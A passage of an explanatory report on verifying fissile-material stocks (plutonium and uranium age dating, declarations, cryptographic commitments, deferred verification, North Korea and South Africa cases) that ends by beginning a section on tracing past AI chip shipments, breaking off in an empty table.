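Tests on plutonium with a documented history suggest that laboratories can come close to this precision. Fitzgerald and Inn (2015), in *HOW OLD IS IT?*, dated the separation of a 38-year-old plutonium-241 standard to within two weeks of the recorded date. This was a favourable case, because the material was a standard for the isotope whose decay is used to calculate the age.

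In 2019, four laboratories compared results on four plutonium standards that differed in age, chemical form and isotopic make-up. They used the americium clock and the three main uranium clocks for plutonium. Mathew, Kayzar-Boggs and colleagues report in *Intercomparison of the Radio-Chronometric Ages of Plutonium-Certified Reference Materials* that laboratories specialising in trace amounts had only slightly larger uncertainties than those handling bulk samples. This matters for inspections because a state is more likely to give up a trace of plutonium than a larger piece.

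Los Alamos National Laboratory later dated three American standards while testing a new resin for separating the elements. *Utilization of traceable standards to validate plutonium isotopic purification* (2025) gives the results alongside those from the 2019 comparison:

| Standard | Manufacturer's date | 2019 comparison | Los Alamos result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM 136 | 30 March 1970 ± 60 days | 23 May 1970 ± 146 days | 16 April 1970 ± 72 days |
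| CRM 137 | 15 September 1970 ± 60 days | 25 December 1970 ± 295 days | 27 August 1970 ± 52 days |
| CRM 138 | 15 September 1963 ± 180 days | 11 October 1963 ± 536 days | 22 September 1963 ± 476 days |

All the measured dates agree with the manufacturer's within the stated errors. The least precise result is for CRM 138, the standard most like weapon plutonium. It contains just under 8 percent plutonium-240, so it would count as weapons grade in Britain, though not in the United States. It also has only 0.08 percent plutonium-241 and 0.01 percent plutonium-238, far less than the other two standards. The scarcity of these faster-decaying isotopes probably explains much of the wider error. An uncertainty of 16 months would still be small enough to tell a batch made in the 1960s from one made in the 1980s, but it might be too large to separate two campaigns a year apart.

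Even the recorded dates of the standards, which are well-documented American materials made to be measured, are open to question. According to the supplier's archive, the purification of CRM 136 finished in January 1971, about nine months after the manufacturer's date in the table. In *Feasibility study for the development of plutonium reference materials for age dating*, Sturm, Richter and colleagues found that publications had used different separation dates for CRM 137. They also pointed out that nobody had proved the original purifications were complete.

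Certified age standards would help settle disputes, because each side could first test its laboratory on a sample with an agreed date. Uranium has such standards, but *Application of plutonium radiochronometry to the analysis of plutonium age dating* reports that plutonium had none and describes a blind test on a candidate material.

The IAEA has been developing its own ability to date plutonium with the americium clock, so that it can check declarations and look for undeclared activities. *Development Of Pu/Am-241 Age Dating Capabilities For Analysis Of Nuclear Materials* (Sturm, Koepf and Bosko, 2021) describes this work at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, and compares mass spectrometry with gamma spectrometry, which measures the radiation a sample emits. Gamma spectrometry needs more plutonium, but the analyst doesn't have to dissolve it.

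### The date of the last purification

The clock starts when a plant purifies the plutonium, which may be long after a reactor made it. Separating plutonium from used fuel starts the clock for the first time. If a weapon factory purifies the same metal again 25 years later, the clock restarts from zero and the first date is lost. A plant may do this for ordinary reasons, such as removing americium-241, whose gamma rays increase workers' radiation dose, before making old plutonium into new parts.

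A model date therefore helps catch some false claims more than others. Suppose the invented state says nobody has purified any of its plutonium for 40 years. The ratio of americium to plutonium-241 should then be about 5.7. If the ratio is 1.0 in one container, that plutonium was last purified no more than 14.5 years ago, and the claim is false. But if the state says it purified old stock that year, the date fits both that explanation and new production. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need the plant's records, the waste or the people who did the work.

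A real purification campaign could also hide new production. Suppose the state dissolves and purifies 1,000 kg of 40-year-old plutonium together with 100 kg of newly produced plutonium. Every clock in the resulting 1,100 kg starts on the same day. Dating the purification, however precisely, would not reveal the added 100 kg, which is more than twelve significant quantities.

Purification can't replace the plutonium-241 that has already decayed, so one trace of the plutonium's earlier history remains even after the americium is removed. If both materials left the reactor with the same isotopic make-up, the old plutonium would have 14 percent of its original plutonium-241 and the mixture would have 22 percent. That is about 54 percent more than inspectors would expect if all the plutonium were old.

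To use this clue, the analyst has to know the initial amount of plutonium-241. A reactor model can estimate it from the burnup, which can be checked against the amount of plutonium-240. The estimate would be much better if the state had kept some of the old batch unpurified for comparison. HEU has no equivalent short-lived isotope, so repurifying it removes more of the evidence.

### Decay products left behind

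No purification is perfect, and any decay product left behind makes the material look older than it is. Suppose a plant purifies 20-year-old plutonium and leaves 5 percent of the americium in it. The ratio falls from 1.60 to 0.08, and the age equation then gives an age of 1.6 years for plutonium purified that day.

The error stays at 1.6 years however much time passes. After another 30 years, the plutonium has a model age of 31.6 years, because the ratio's growth rate depends only on its current value.

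The error does depend on how old the plutonium was when the plant purified it:

| Age before purification | Americium left behind | Extra model age |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | 1.6 years |
| 60 years | 5% | 12.3 years |
| 60 years | 0.1% | 4 months |

Old plutonium contains so much americium for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 that if purification leaves 5 percent of the americium behind, the newly purified plutonium will appear to be twelve years old. States with plutonium from the 1960s would therefore have to purify it much more thoroughly than they did when it was new for the new purification date to be reliable.

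This error can hide what most concerns inspectors, which is plutonium made after a state claimed to have stopped. Incomplete purification makes such plutonium look older, perhaps old enough to fit the declaration. According to Williams and colleagues, an accurate model age gives only a maximum age. A recent model date is strong evidence of recent work on the material, but an old date doesn't rule out recent work.

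Comparing clocks can often reveal the problem. In an example from the Livermore manual, the uranium-235 clock gives a model age of 17.4 years for a piece of plutonium, while the uranium-236 clock gives 9.5 years. Both decay products are uranium, so a chemical process should remove them equally well. The plutonium most likely contained some other uranium that was rich in uranium-235. The younger age is the better estimate, and at least 46 percent of the uranium-235 in the sample must have been there at the start.

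Chemists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found both good and bad cases when they dated two American plutonium metals in a 2018 study. The older metal came from the early 1960s, when plants commonly purified plutonium in solution. All the clocks gave dates in 1959 or 1960, so the process had removed the uranium, americium and neptunium effectively.

The younger metal took its final form on 24 August 1982, but its clocks gave different dates, all earlier than 1982. By then plants were also using newer purification methods such as molten salt extraction, which moves americium from liquid plutonium metal into a molten salt. The leftover elements showed that the metal had been purified at least twice, using a combination of methods.

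Without the paperwork, an inspector would have had good reason to doubt the second metal's dates but could not have determined that the true date was 24 August 1982. If the owner had claimed to have stopped all plutonium work before that date, the clocks alone could not have disproved the claim. Their disagreement was still useful because it revealed an earlier purification, which would have stayed hidden if the clocks had agreed on a single date.

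### Blended batches

Mixing batches also confuses the dates. Suppose the invented state blends 100 kg of plutonium purified 10 years ago with 900 kg purified 40 years ago, without purifying the mixture. If both batches started with the same isotopic make-up, the clocks give these model ages:

| Clock | Model age of the blend |
|---|---|
| Americium-241 / plutonium-241 | 34.1 years |
| Uranium-234 / plutonium-238 | 36.7 years |
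| Uranium-236 / plutonium-240 | 37.0 years |

The uranium-236 clock gives 37 years, almost exactly the average age by weight. The americium clock gives a lower age, 34 years, because the newer batch has much more plutonium-241 left per kilogram and so affects the ratio more. No plant processed this plutonium at either date, but the difference between the clocks is larger than the error a good laboratory should make.

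Inspectors still could not be sure they had found a blend. A single batch purified 34 years ago could give similar readings if the plant had removed nearly all the americium but left some uranium behind. Williams and colleagues note that this is common, because plutonium plants generally remove americium more efficiently than uranium. The readings would justify asking for the processing records, and for samples from any batches the state had not blended.

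Blending before measurement also destroys information about individual campaigns. If a state has 50 containers from 50 campaigns, inspectors can date each one and compare the results with the declared schedule. Once the state melts the contents together, inspectors have only one set of average ages to compare with all 50 entries. Sampling each container before the state consolidates its stock would preserve the individual dates at little cost.

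### The slower uranium clocks

HEU decays far more slowly than plutonium, so its decay products are scarce. A year after purification, it contains fewer than three atoms of thorium-230 for every million atoms of uranium-234, and after 60 years it contains about 169. After 60 years, it contains only 59 atoms of protactinium-231 for every billion atoms of uranium-235.

Both ratios grow almost in proportion to time, and the parent isotope does not run out as plutonium-241 does. Older uranium therefore contains more decay product to measure, and the same small contamination distorts the result less. The error in days still grows with age, because a 1 percent error in the ratio produces a 1 percent error in the age. At 60 years, that is about seven months, three times the error of the americium clock.

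Laboratories can get the error below 1 percent. The Livermore manual reports a model date of 9 July 2012, with an uncertainty of 4.5 days, for a uranium test sample about a year and a half old. For older material, the manual uses 20 years ± 30 days, or about 0.4 percent, as a realistic figure. If the error stayed at 0.4 percent, laboratories could date 60-year-old HEU to within about three months.

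Leftover thorium and protactinium can still make uranium appear older than it is. If 60-year-old HEU is purified but 5 percent of its thorium remains, its model age is three years too high (5 percent of 60). The same mistake with americium in plutonium adds 12.3 years. The uranium clocks are less precise than the americium clock, but poor purification of old material causes much smaller errors in them.

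Analysts can also check the two uranium clocks against each other, because thorium and protactinium are different elements. Williams and colleagues describe a sample with a thorium date of April 2003 and a protactinium date of October 1941. The sample can't be older than the thorium date, so the plant must have removed the thorium well and left some protactinium behind. An analyst who measured only protactinium would have dated the material to before the first reactor.

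It can be hard to tell which step the date refers to for HEU as well. An enrichment plant produces uranium hexafluoride gas, which other plants convert to oxide or metal and may then alloy and cast into parts. Any of these steps might remove decay products and restart the clock, or add contamination that makes the uranium look older. A date from a weapon part may therefore refer to the metalworking rather than the enrichment. If the state later recast the part, the date could be later still.

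### Dating single particles

Inspectors often collect only dust, by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. If it is HEU with 1 percent uranium-234, it will contain about 22,000 atoms of thorium-230 after 60 years. Williams and colleagues assume that a modern mass spectrometer detects about 1 percent of the atoms, or about 220 in this case. Random variation in a count that small gives an error of about 7 percent, or four years, even if the measurement is otherwise perfect.

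For a particle only five years old, the instrument would detect about 18 thorium atoms, and the error would be more than a year. That is still precise enough to distinguish five-year-old HEU from HEU made in the 1960s. But a particle this small contains too little protactinium to provide a useful second date, so an analyst has no good way to check whether the purification was complete. Larger particles help a great deal because doubling the diameter gives eight times as many atoms.

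Plutonium particles contain more decay products. A plutonium oxide particle of the same size, with 6 percent plutonium-240, would have about 5 million atoms of uranium-236 after 60 years. Dating a single particle by its americium is harder, because the laboratory must chemically separate the americium from the plutonium without losing either. Dating by uranium-235 or uranium-236 avoids that step. Laboratories have dated older plutonium this way to within 1 or 2 percent, using less than a billionth of a gram. But a one-micrometre particle contains only about 5 trillionths of a gram of plutonium, and even slight contamination with uranium would make it look older.

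### Faking an old date

A state could try to make new plutonium look old by adding decay products. This is realistic, since Sturm, Richter and colleagues list mixing purified parent isotopes with their decay products as one way to make an age standard.

Making new plutonium look old would be hard to do convincingly. Suppose a state has 100 kg of new plutonium with 0.5 percent plutonium-241 and wants it to look 40 years old. The state would need to add about 2.8 kg of americium-241 to raise the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 to 5.7. An analyst could then calculate that, to produce that much americium in 40 years, the batch would have had to start with 3.5 percent plutonium-241. That is seven times the real amount and far too high for weapon-grade plutonium.

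The state would also have to add uranium with the right mix of isotopes to make the other clocks agree. If plutonium contains one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, its decay produces about 0.37 atoms of uranium-236 for every atom of uranium-235. Ordinary uranium has almost no uranium-236, so adding it would make the plutonium look much older by the uranium-235 clock than by the uranium-236 clock.

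Old HEU would be easier to imitate than old plutonium, because it contains only tiny quantities of decay products and has no fast-decaying isotope that would reveal the forgery. A state would need to add the right amounts of thorium-230 and protactinium-231 and mix both evenly into the metal.

### North Korea in 1992

In its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in spring 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled freshly purified plutonium.

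Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that the americium in the glove-box samples pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Americium dating works well on material this young. In 1992 the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would have been about 0.16 for plutonium purified in 1989, 0.10 for 1990 and 0.05 for 1991, differences much larger than any likely measurement error.

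Incomplete purification is a poor explanation for these dates. It cannot account for the 1991 date, because leftover americium only makes plutonium look older. To make the 1990 plutonium appear to date from 1989, the plant would have had to leave nearly a quarter of the americium in it, even if all the plutonium-241 in the fuel had formed when the reactor started in 1986.

Other measurements contradicted the declaration. Plutonium from a single campaign should have the same isotopic make-up in the product as in the waste. Albright reports that all the samples were low in plutonium-240, about 2.25 to 2.5 percent overall, but that its share in the waste and glove boxes differed from its share in the separated plutonium. North Korea said waste from a small 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its account could explain a few of the inconsistencies,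 but not the glove-box measurements.

The dates could not show how much plutonium North Korea had hidden. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) said the undeclared plutonium could amount to grams or kilograms. By Albright's estimate, the declared fuel rods had contained about 0.13 kg. If North Korea had also unloaded half or all of the reactor's fuel in 1989, that fuel would have contained another 7 to 14 kg. A few specks from a glove box would look the same in either case. To learn more, inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused.

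Inspectors had the advantage of arriving within about three years of the events, at a plant that had done little other work. If the same samples had survived until 2026, the three ratios would be about 4.8, 4.5 and 4.3. A laboratory with a 1 percent error could still tell the campaigns apart, because that error corresponds to only about two months. New samples from the glove boxes would be much harder to interpret. North Korea resumed reprocessing at the plant in 2003, so wiping the same surfaces today could pick up plutonium from both the early campaigns and later ones.

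## Why an early baseline declaration matters

North Korea's 1992 declaration was false, but it gave inspectors a specific claim to check. North Korea had declared a single campaign in 1990, while americium dating showed that plutonium had been purified in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Without the declaration, those dates would have shown only when plutonium was purified and would not have been evidence of concealment.

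A declaration made forty years later would also commit a state to a set of figures, but inspectors would have far less to compare them with. The state would know this and could choose its figures accordingly.

### What changes with the date

Suppose a state has two old reactors, one intact and one scrapped. If it declares now, it can understate the scrapped reactor's output and report the other's truthfully, because inspectors can take samples only from the intact core. If it had declared while both were running, it would have had to choose its false figures without knowing which reactor would survive. It also couldn't have known what laboratories would later be able to measure. Someone falsifying plutonium figures in 1980 had no reason to make them agree with the titanium isotopes in the graphite, since researchers began to consider using those isotopes to estimate plutonium production only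 in the early 1990s.

An early declaration also makes later changes easier to follow. Suppose the invented state declares its 4,400 kg of plutonium, inspectors weigh it, and over the next twenty years 1,000 kg ends up in waste. If inspectors measure that waste to within 1 percent, the error is only 10 kg, and the uncertainty in the expected stock stays at about 308 kg. If nobody measures it and the state later estimates the amount to within 30 percent, the uncertainty grows to 430 kg. The baseline keeps the original uncertainty from growing, though it doesn't reduce it. And if inspectors later find 3,250 kg instead of 3,400, the state can't blame the missing 150 kg on a spill in 1961, because inspectors had already weighed that plutonium at the time of the declaration.

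Declaring early also gives a government a reason to keep its records. British law required companies to keep HEU records for only 30 years, and companies destroyed some when they reached that age, according to an official explanation quoted in *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2017). The practice had stopped by the time Britain published its HEU account in 2006, "but too late for the purposes of this review". A company could have thrown out a 1955 ledger in 1985. If Britain had already declared a figure by then, officials would have known that they might need the ledger to defend it.

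A dishonest state has an incentive to discard production records that could expose it. An early declaration that lists the surviving records would let inspectors tell if any later went missing.

### The initial report to the IAEA

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons already have to make a declaration of this kind. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for their inspection agreements. A state agrees to accept inspections, or safeguards, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It must send the IAEA an initial report listing that material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.

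A well-organised state can meet that deadline because it has to report only what it holds now. States are not legally required to give details of past production, as Göttsche points out in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. Inspectors can check the listed items fairly quickly, but judging whether the list is complete takes much longer, and the agreement sets no deadline for it.

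The IAEA may eventually reach a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It does so only if the state has also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and only after resolving every inconsistency it has found. UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017) counts 69 states with this conclusion at the end of 2016, none of which had nuclear weapons.

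Verifying past production can take years even when the government cooperates, as it did in Canada. Canada separated about 17 kg of plutonium between 1949 and 1954, and between 1959 and 1964 it made about 250 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in fuel for the United States. The total was about 33 significant quantities. After its additional protocol took effect in 2000, Canada gave the IAEA more than 300,000 pages of records, and the agency reached its broader conclusion in 2005.

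Canada, Germany and Japan all had large civilian programmes when they joined the NPT. In the 2017 UNIDIR collection, Glaser and Göttsche use them as examples of states whose initial reports nobody had fully verified at the start, but in which confidence grew over years of inspections. That experience is encouraging, although it mostly concerns what happened after the baseline. Twenty years of inspections that find no problems are good evidence that a state has not diverted the material on its list, but much weaker evidence that the list was complete.

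### South Africa

South Africa is the most favourable case so far. It secretly dismantled its six weapons, joined the NPT in 1991 and submitted its initial report. President de Klerk revealed the weapon programme only in 1993, when inspectors were already at work. The programme had made about 990 kg of HEU, but production had stopped only a few years before, so the inspectors could consult thousands of pages of records and speak to the people who had run the plants.

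In one of two calculations Kretzschmar describes, inspectors compared the uranium-235 that had entered the enrichment plant with the amount that had left it. This was difficult because the plant had enriched uranium to different levels at different times, some material was stuck in filters and pipes, and the operators had discarded the tails without measuring them properly. The poorly measured tails caused the 526 kg uncertainty in the balance, though the actual gap was at most about 105 kg, or four significant quantities.

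Inspectors also used the daily operating records to calculate how much HEU the plant should have made. At first they overestimated its performance, which made it look as if the plant had made more HEU than South Africa had declared. After a good deal of work with the South Africans, they learned that uranium had unexpectedly stuck in the filters early on and that the operators had shut the plant down for a time. The inspectors could correct their estimate because people who knew the plant were still around to explain what had happened. If they had made the same mistake forty years later, they might have taken the discrepancy as a sign of hidden uranium.

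The tails and other waste also still existed, so inspectors could eventually measure them properly. The IAEA reached its broader conclusion for South Africa in 2010, nineteen years after the country joined the NPT.

The United States published its first plutonium account in 1996, 52 years after it began production. Britain published one in 2000, nearly half a century after it started. Both governments found gaps that they could no longer fully explain. South Africa declared earlier, but its accounts were probably worse in percentage terms. A gap of 105 kg would be more than 10 percent of the HEU it had made. The American plutonium gap is about 2.5 percent of the measured stock, and the British one is 1.7 percent of the plutonium that Aldermaston received. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large.

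South Africa's gap was tolerable mainly because the programme was small. In the UNIDIR collection, the Russian arms control researcher Anatoli Diakov calculates that a 1 percent gap would be 8 tonnes of American HEU or 12 tonnes of Russian HEU, enough for 400 to 600 weapons. South Africa also started decades after the United States, when instruments were better. Its early declaration seems to have made the gap easier to explain, but one small programme can't show how much an early declaration would help a large one.

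### Committing to figures without publishing them

Governments often refuse to declare because the figures are secret. A state can still commit to its figures by publishing a hash of the declaration, as the researchers did for one of JEEP II's data files. Years later it can release the declaration, and anyone can check it against the hash.

The hash alone would not keep a simple declaration secret. If the invented state hashed the number 4,400, an outsider could hash every whole number up to 10,000 on a laptop and see which one matched. The state therefore has to add a long random number to the declaration before hashing it, and keep that number secret until it reveals the declaration.

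A single hash also forces the state to reveal everything at once. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme that avoids this, using North Korea as an example. The United States wants a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but that list would also be a list of targets if talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and then reveal it one site at a time.

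The scheme divides a map of the country into 151,200 points, about a mile apart. For each point, North Korea records what is there, or that nothing is, and hashes the entry with a random number. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. North Korea publishes only that final hash.

To reveal a site, North Korea would release its entry and random number, along with the 18 other hashes needed to recalculate the top one. If the result matches, the entry was part of the original declaration, and nobody learns anything about the other 151,199 points. An entry can have layers, so that North Korea could first reveal a storage site's location and then, just before an inspection, reveal the amount of plutonium there.

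The scheme also helps check whether the declaration is complete. If American analysts suspect a building that North Korea hasn't mentioned, they can give its coordinates and ask to see the entry. North Korea could not add the site to its list after hearing the question. If the entry lists a site, both sides can schedule an inspection. If it lists nothing, inspectors need to go and look, and a hidden store at that spot would prove the original declaration was false.

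Philippe and colleagues note that a state could commit to production records in the same way. The invented state's reactor ran for a little over 34 years, so the state would have about 410 monthly logs. If it had falsified 20 of them, inspectors who picked 30 at random would have a 79 percent chance of opening at least one false log. They would still have to recognise it as false, for example by comparing it with fuel records.

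Once the state has published the top hash, inspectors can verify that it has not changed an entry since. If they also include a random number of their own in each entry, they can verify that the state wrote the entry after receiving that number. Neither check can show that a reactor ran at 500 megawatts in 1974, because a false entry produces a hash as valid as a true one.

The hash function would also have to remain secure for decades. With a modern 256-bit hash, finding two documents with the same hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make. But older functions have failed. After years of warnings about SHA-1, once a common standard, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A state that could do this before committing could prepare two declarations and choose between them later. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining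 several hash functions, so that the commitment holds as long as one of them is secure. If doubts arose later, the state could commit again with newer functions.

In related work on warheads, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) looks for ways to encourage early steps by states reluctant to make baseline declarations. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. In principle, such a proof could show that the secret figures for every site add up to a published total, though this would show only that the figures are consistent with each other.

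A more basic weakness of secret commitments is that nobody can test the figures while they are hidden, and the evidence keeps disappearing. A state that published a hash today and revealed its declaration in 2066 would have committed itself early, but inspectors could check the declaration only against the evidence that remained by then. A hash is therefore much more useful if the state also keeps its records and lets inspectors seal samples of its graphite and waste.

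### Leaving the weapons until last

UNIDIR proposes another way around secrecy, called deferred verification. A state would divide its nuclear complex into two segments. The closed segment would contain its weapons, their components and any other material it wanted to keep from inspectors. The open segment would contain everything else, including every plant capable of producing fissile material. The state would declare the exact mass of plutonium and HEU in the closed segment, but inspectors would not go in to measure it.

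This works because a state probably knows the amount of material in each weapon to the gram. The large uncertainties come from old production and waste, which would be in the open segment. After its declaration, the state could remove material from the closed segment but never add any. It would convert the removed material into a form with no secret properties, and inspectors would then weigh it. When the closed segment was empty, inspectors could enter, and the total they had weighed should equal the declared amount.

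Suppose the invented state puts 3,000 kg of its plutonium in the closed segment and removes the last of it after 40 years. If the plutonium was initially 6 percent plutonium-240 and 0.5 percent plutonium-241, about 17 kg, or two significant quantities, would have decayed by then. Inspectors would need to know the isotopic make-up to account for this loss, but the correction is simple.

Deferred verification would expose a state that had declared more plutonium than it had, because the state would run out before reaching the declared 3,000 kg. It is less effective at catching a state that had declared too little. If the closed segment held 3,100 kg, the state could move the extra 100 kg elsewhere before inspectors entered, and the removals would still add up to 3,000 kg. Inspectors could detect this only by reconstructing past production, and the uncertainty in that estimate is ±308 kg at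 best with the original logs, or 221 kg with a well-documented core.

Inspectors should start on the open segment straight away, because the logs, cores and waste tanks get harder to check as time passes. They can weigh the weapons later, since the plutonium in them will still be there. UNIDIR expects that verifying a large programme could take decades even with good cooperation. It also admits that the rules would encourage states to put as much material as possible into the closed segment before declaring.

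A closed segment need not reveal much about individual weapons. The United States has already published a single figure of 67.7 tonnes for the plutonium in its active weapons and in the weapons and components stored at its Pantex plant in Texas. Because the figure combines these stocks, nobody can use it to calculate the average amount in a weapon.

### The case for waiting

Early figures can be badly wrong. If the United States had declared its plutonium in 1970, it would have used the original records for the Rocky Flats waste, which understated the plutonium in that waste by 769 kg. The expected stock would have been too high by the same amount, and other governments might have wrongly suspected the country of hiding the difference. A cautious official could reasonably prefer to wait for better figures.

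Diakov expects states to declare in phases, with later declarations correcting the first and adding detail. This lets states fix honest mistakes, but a state could also use corrections to gradually explain away missing material. Inspectors should keep every earlier version and ask for the evidence behind each change. A correction based on measuring a waste drum deserves more trust than one based only on reinterpreting an old ledger. Philippe and colleagues describe how each new commitment could include the hash of the previous one, so that a state couldn't quietly drop an embarrassing version.

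Verification methods also improve with time. According to Wood and colleagues, laboratories had no working method for reactor graphite when Fetter made his proposal, but by 2012 they had demonstrated one on a full-size reactor, extended it to reactors with low neutron exposure and begun adapting it for heavy-water reactors. Inspectors could therefore have tested a 1990 declaration much better in 2012 than when the state made it.

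The prospect of new verification methods is a good reason to keep testing a declaration for decades, but it gives a state little reason to delay making one. If the cores and samples still exist, new methods would work better on an old declaration than on a new one, because the state would have chosen its figures before it knew about the tests.

Outsiders' estimates can also improve. Memoirs and newly released documents have filled in parts of Russia's production history. Earlier estimates of China's production of weapon-grade plutonium ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes, while a more recent one that Wood and colleagues cite is 2 ± 0.5 tonnes. The highest earlier estimate exceeds the recent one by more than 500 significant quantities. The remaining ±0.5 tonnes still equals 62 significant quantities, and China could probably reduce that by opening its records. But a government has to decide to declassify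 its documents, and it may do so only after the people who could explain them have died.

Some doubts apply to any declaration, early or late. Diakov lists what inspectors would need to know about a reactor, including its coolant flow, its operating temperatures and the origin of each batch of fuel, and concludes that they can never establish that a declaration is complete. Glaser and Göttsche accept that uncertainties equivalent to hundreds of warheads may remain when a state first declares, but they argue that inspectors will learn more each year and that a state which helps to resolve inconsistencies gives others grounds for confidence. Both positions seem right. The error in kilograms may never reach zero, but a state that answers questions while inspectors can still check the answers gives much better evidence of honesty than one that produces the same figures when inspectors can no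 longer check them.

### Uncertainty that measurement can't settle

Someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In a 2026 article in the German journal *Zeitschrift für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, Kretzschmar, Ostermann and Rademacher argue that nuclear archaeology will probably always leave significant uncertainty, and that this uncertainty has social and political as well as technical sources. What inspectors know depends on the people and institutions involved and on how they work. The article therefore also examines how "nonknowledge" arises during verification.

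Old accounting terms were the obstacle to verifying past production at Dounreay, and secrecy was the obstacle for Britain's lower-grade military plutonium. A better mass spectrometer would not have helped in either case. In South Africa, inspectors accepted an imperfect material balance partly because the government had opened its plants and answered their questions.

Cooperation is only limited evidence, because a state that wants to hide 100 kg has every reason to be helpful about the rest. Göttsche roughly estimates that the uncertainty for North Korea amounts to about seven warheads, assuming 35 kg of plutonium known to within 10 percent and 750 kg of HEU known to within 20 percent. Whether that matters is a political question, and the answer would probably be different in Seoul than in Brussels. But governments need physical evidence to know whether the uncertainty is seven warheads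 or thirty, and they can't discuss the question sensibly without knowing that.

### Proposals and what governments have done

In 2010 the members of the NPT encouraged the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard reporting form. The reports these states submitted in 2014 contained very few numbers, according to Glaser and Göttsche. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, proposed a more detailed form.

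The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published a study of baseline declarations in 2014. Göttsche quotes its argument that preparing these declarations could lead all states to characterise and account for their weapons-usable material, which would also help them protect it from theft. UNIDIR proposed deferred verification in 2017. The proposal would work best as part of a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, but negotiations on that treaty had not begun.

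The United States and Britain had published their main accounts before either proposal appeared. They were still the only nuclear-armed states to have declared their military stocks when Göttsche last revised his article in 2023, and no other appears to have done so by 2026. All five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have reported their civilian plutonium to the IAEA, so they can evidently produce such figures when they want to, although China has not kept up its annual reports.

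The prospects for a treaty have worsened. *Prospects for Nuclear Verification in Times of Uncertainty and Crises* (VCDNP, 2026), a report on a workshop held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes treaty-based verification as in decline after the expiry of New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. UNIDIR has since looked at how states might verify commitments made without a treaty.

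Some useful steps need no treaty. A government could hash its production archive and publish the hash now, without revealing any figures. In *Nukleare Archäologie*, Glaser (2022) proposes a framework for preserving the history of nuclear facilities and argues that countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany, could help develop it. Göttsche suggests starting by inspecting one or two years of records from one facility, without taking measurements. The United States would be a natural place to try this because it has already published each site's annual plutonium production, which inspectors could compare with the logs.

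## What evidence a past AI chip shipment leaves, and how long it lasts

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. If governments agreed to declare or limit their computing power, inspectors could count the chips a state showed them. To judge whether the state had left any out, they would have to know how many it had received. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and its investigators already try to work this out for individual shipments.

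Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in discrete units with serial numbers. But plutonium's isotopes carry evidence of its past, while most evidence of a chip's past comes from records that other people kept.

### From factory to scrap

Nvidia designs the H100 but doesn't manufacture it. For a chip made in 2023, a foundry produced it on a silicon wafer with dozens of others, and a packaging plant joined it to its memory. Both companies log the chip's batch and test results, mainly to trace defects, and largely decide for themselves how long to keep the logs. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, added checks for foundries and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

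A server builder then installs the chip, usually with seven others, and records which chips went into which server. Much of the later paperwork identifies only the server, so without that record an inspector who has a chip's number may be unable to link the chip to a shipment.

When the server goes abroad, the exporter produces an invoice, a packing list and an electronic export filing. The buyer may sign an end-user certificate, which states who will use the machine and where. Even honest sales records can give the wrong location. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips operate there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries.

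The data centre that receives the server lists it in an asset register, logs its repairs and pays for its electricity. Governments are starting to ask for some of this information. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under an American rule issued the same month, exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These measures will help much more with future shipments than with a server that arrived in 2023.

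After a few years the operator may replace the server and sell it. A broker might buy a whole pallet on an invoice that gives only the model and quantity, then sell the parts separately. According to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025), Nvidia says it tracks sales of its chips, including older ones on the secondary market. That may be true of resellers that deal with the company, but a private buyer has little reason to report a purchase. Nvidia also says it does not repair or support restricted products, so its repair records are unlikely to include a chip that reached China illegally.

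Finally, a recycler destroys the chip and may issue a certificate. If the certificate lists serial numbers, inspectors can take the chip off their count. If it gives only a weight, a state could claim to have scrapped chips it still has, just as it could overstate the plutonium it lost to waste.

| Stage | Main records | Holder | Usual retention | What ends the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
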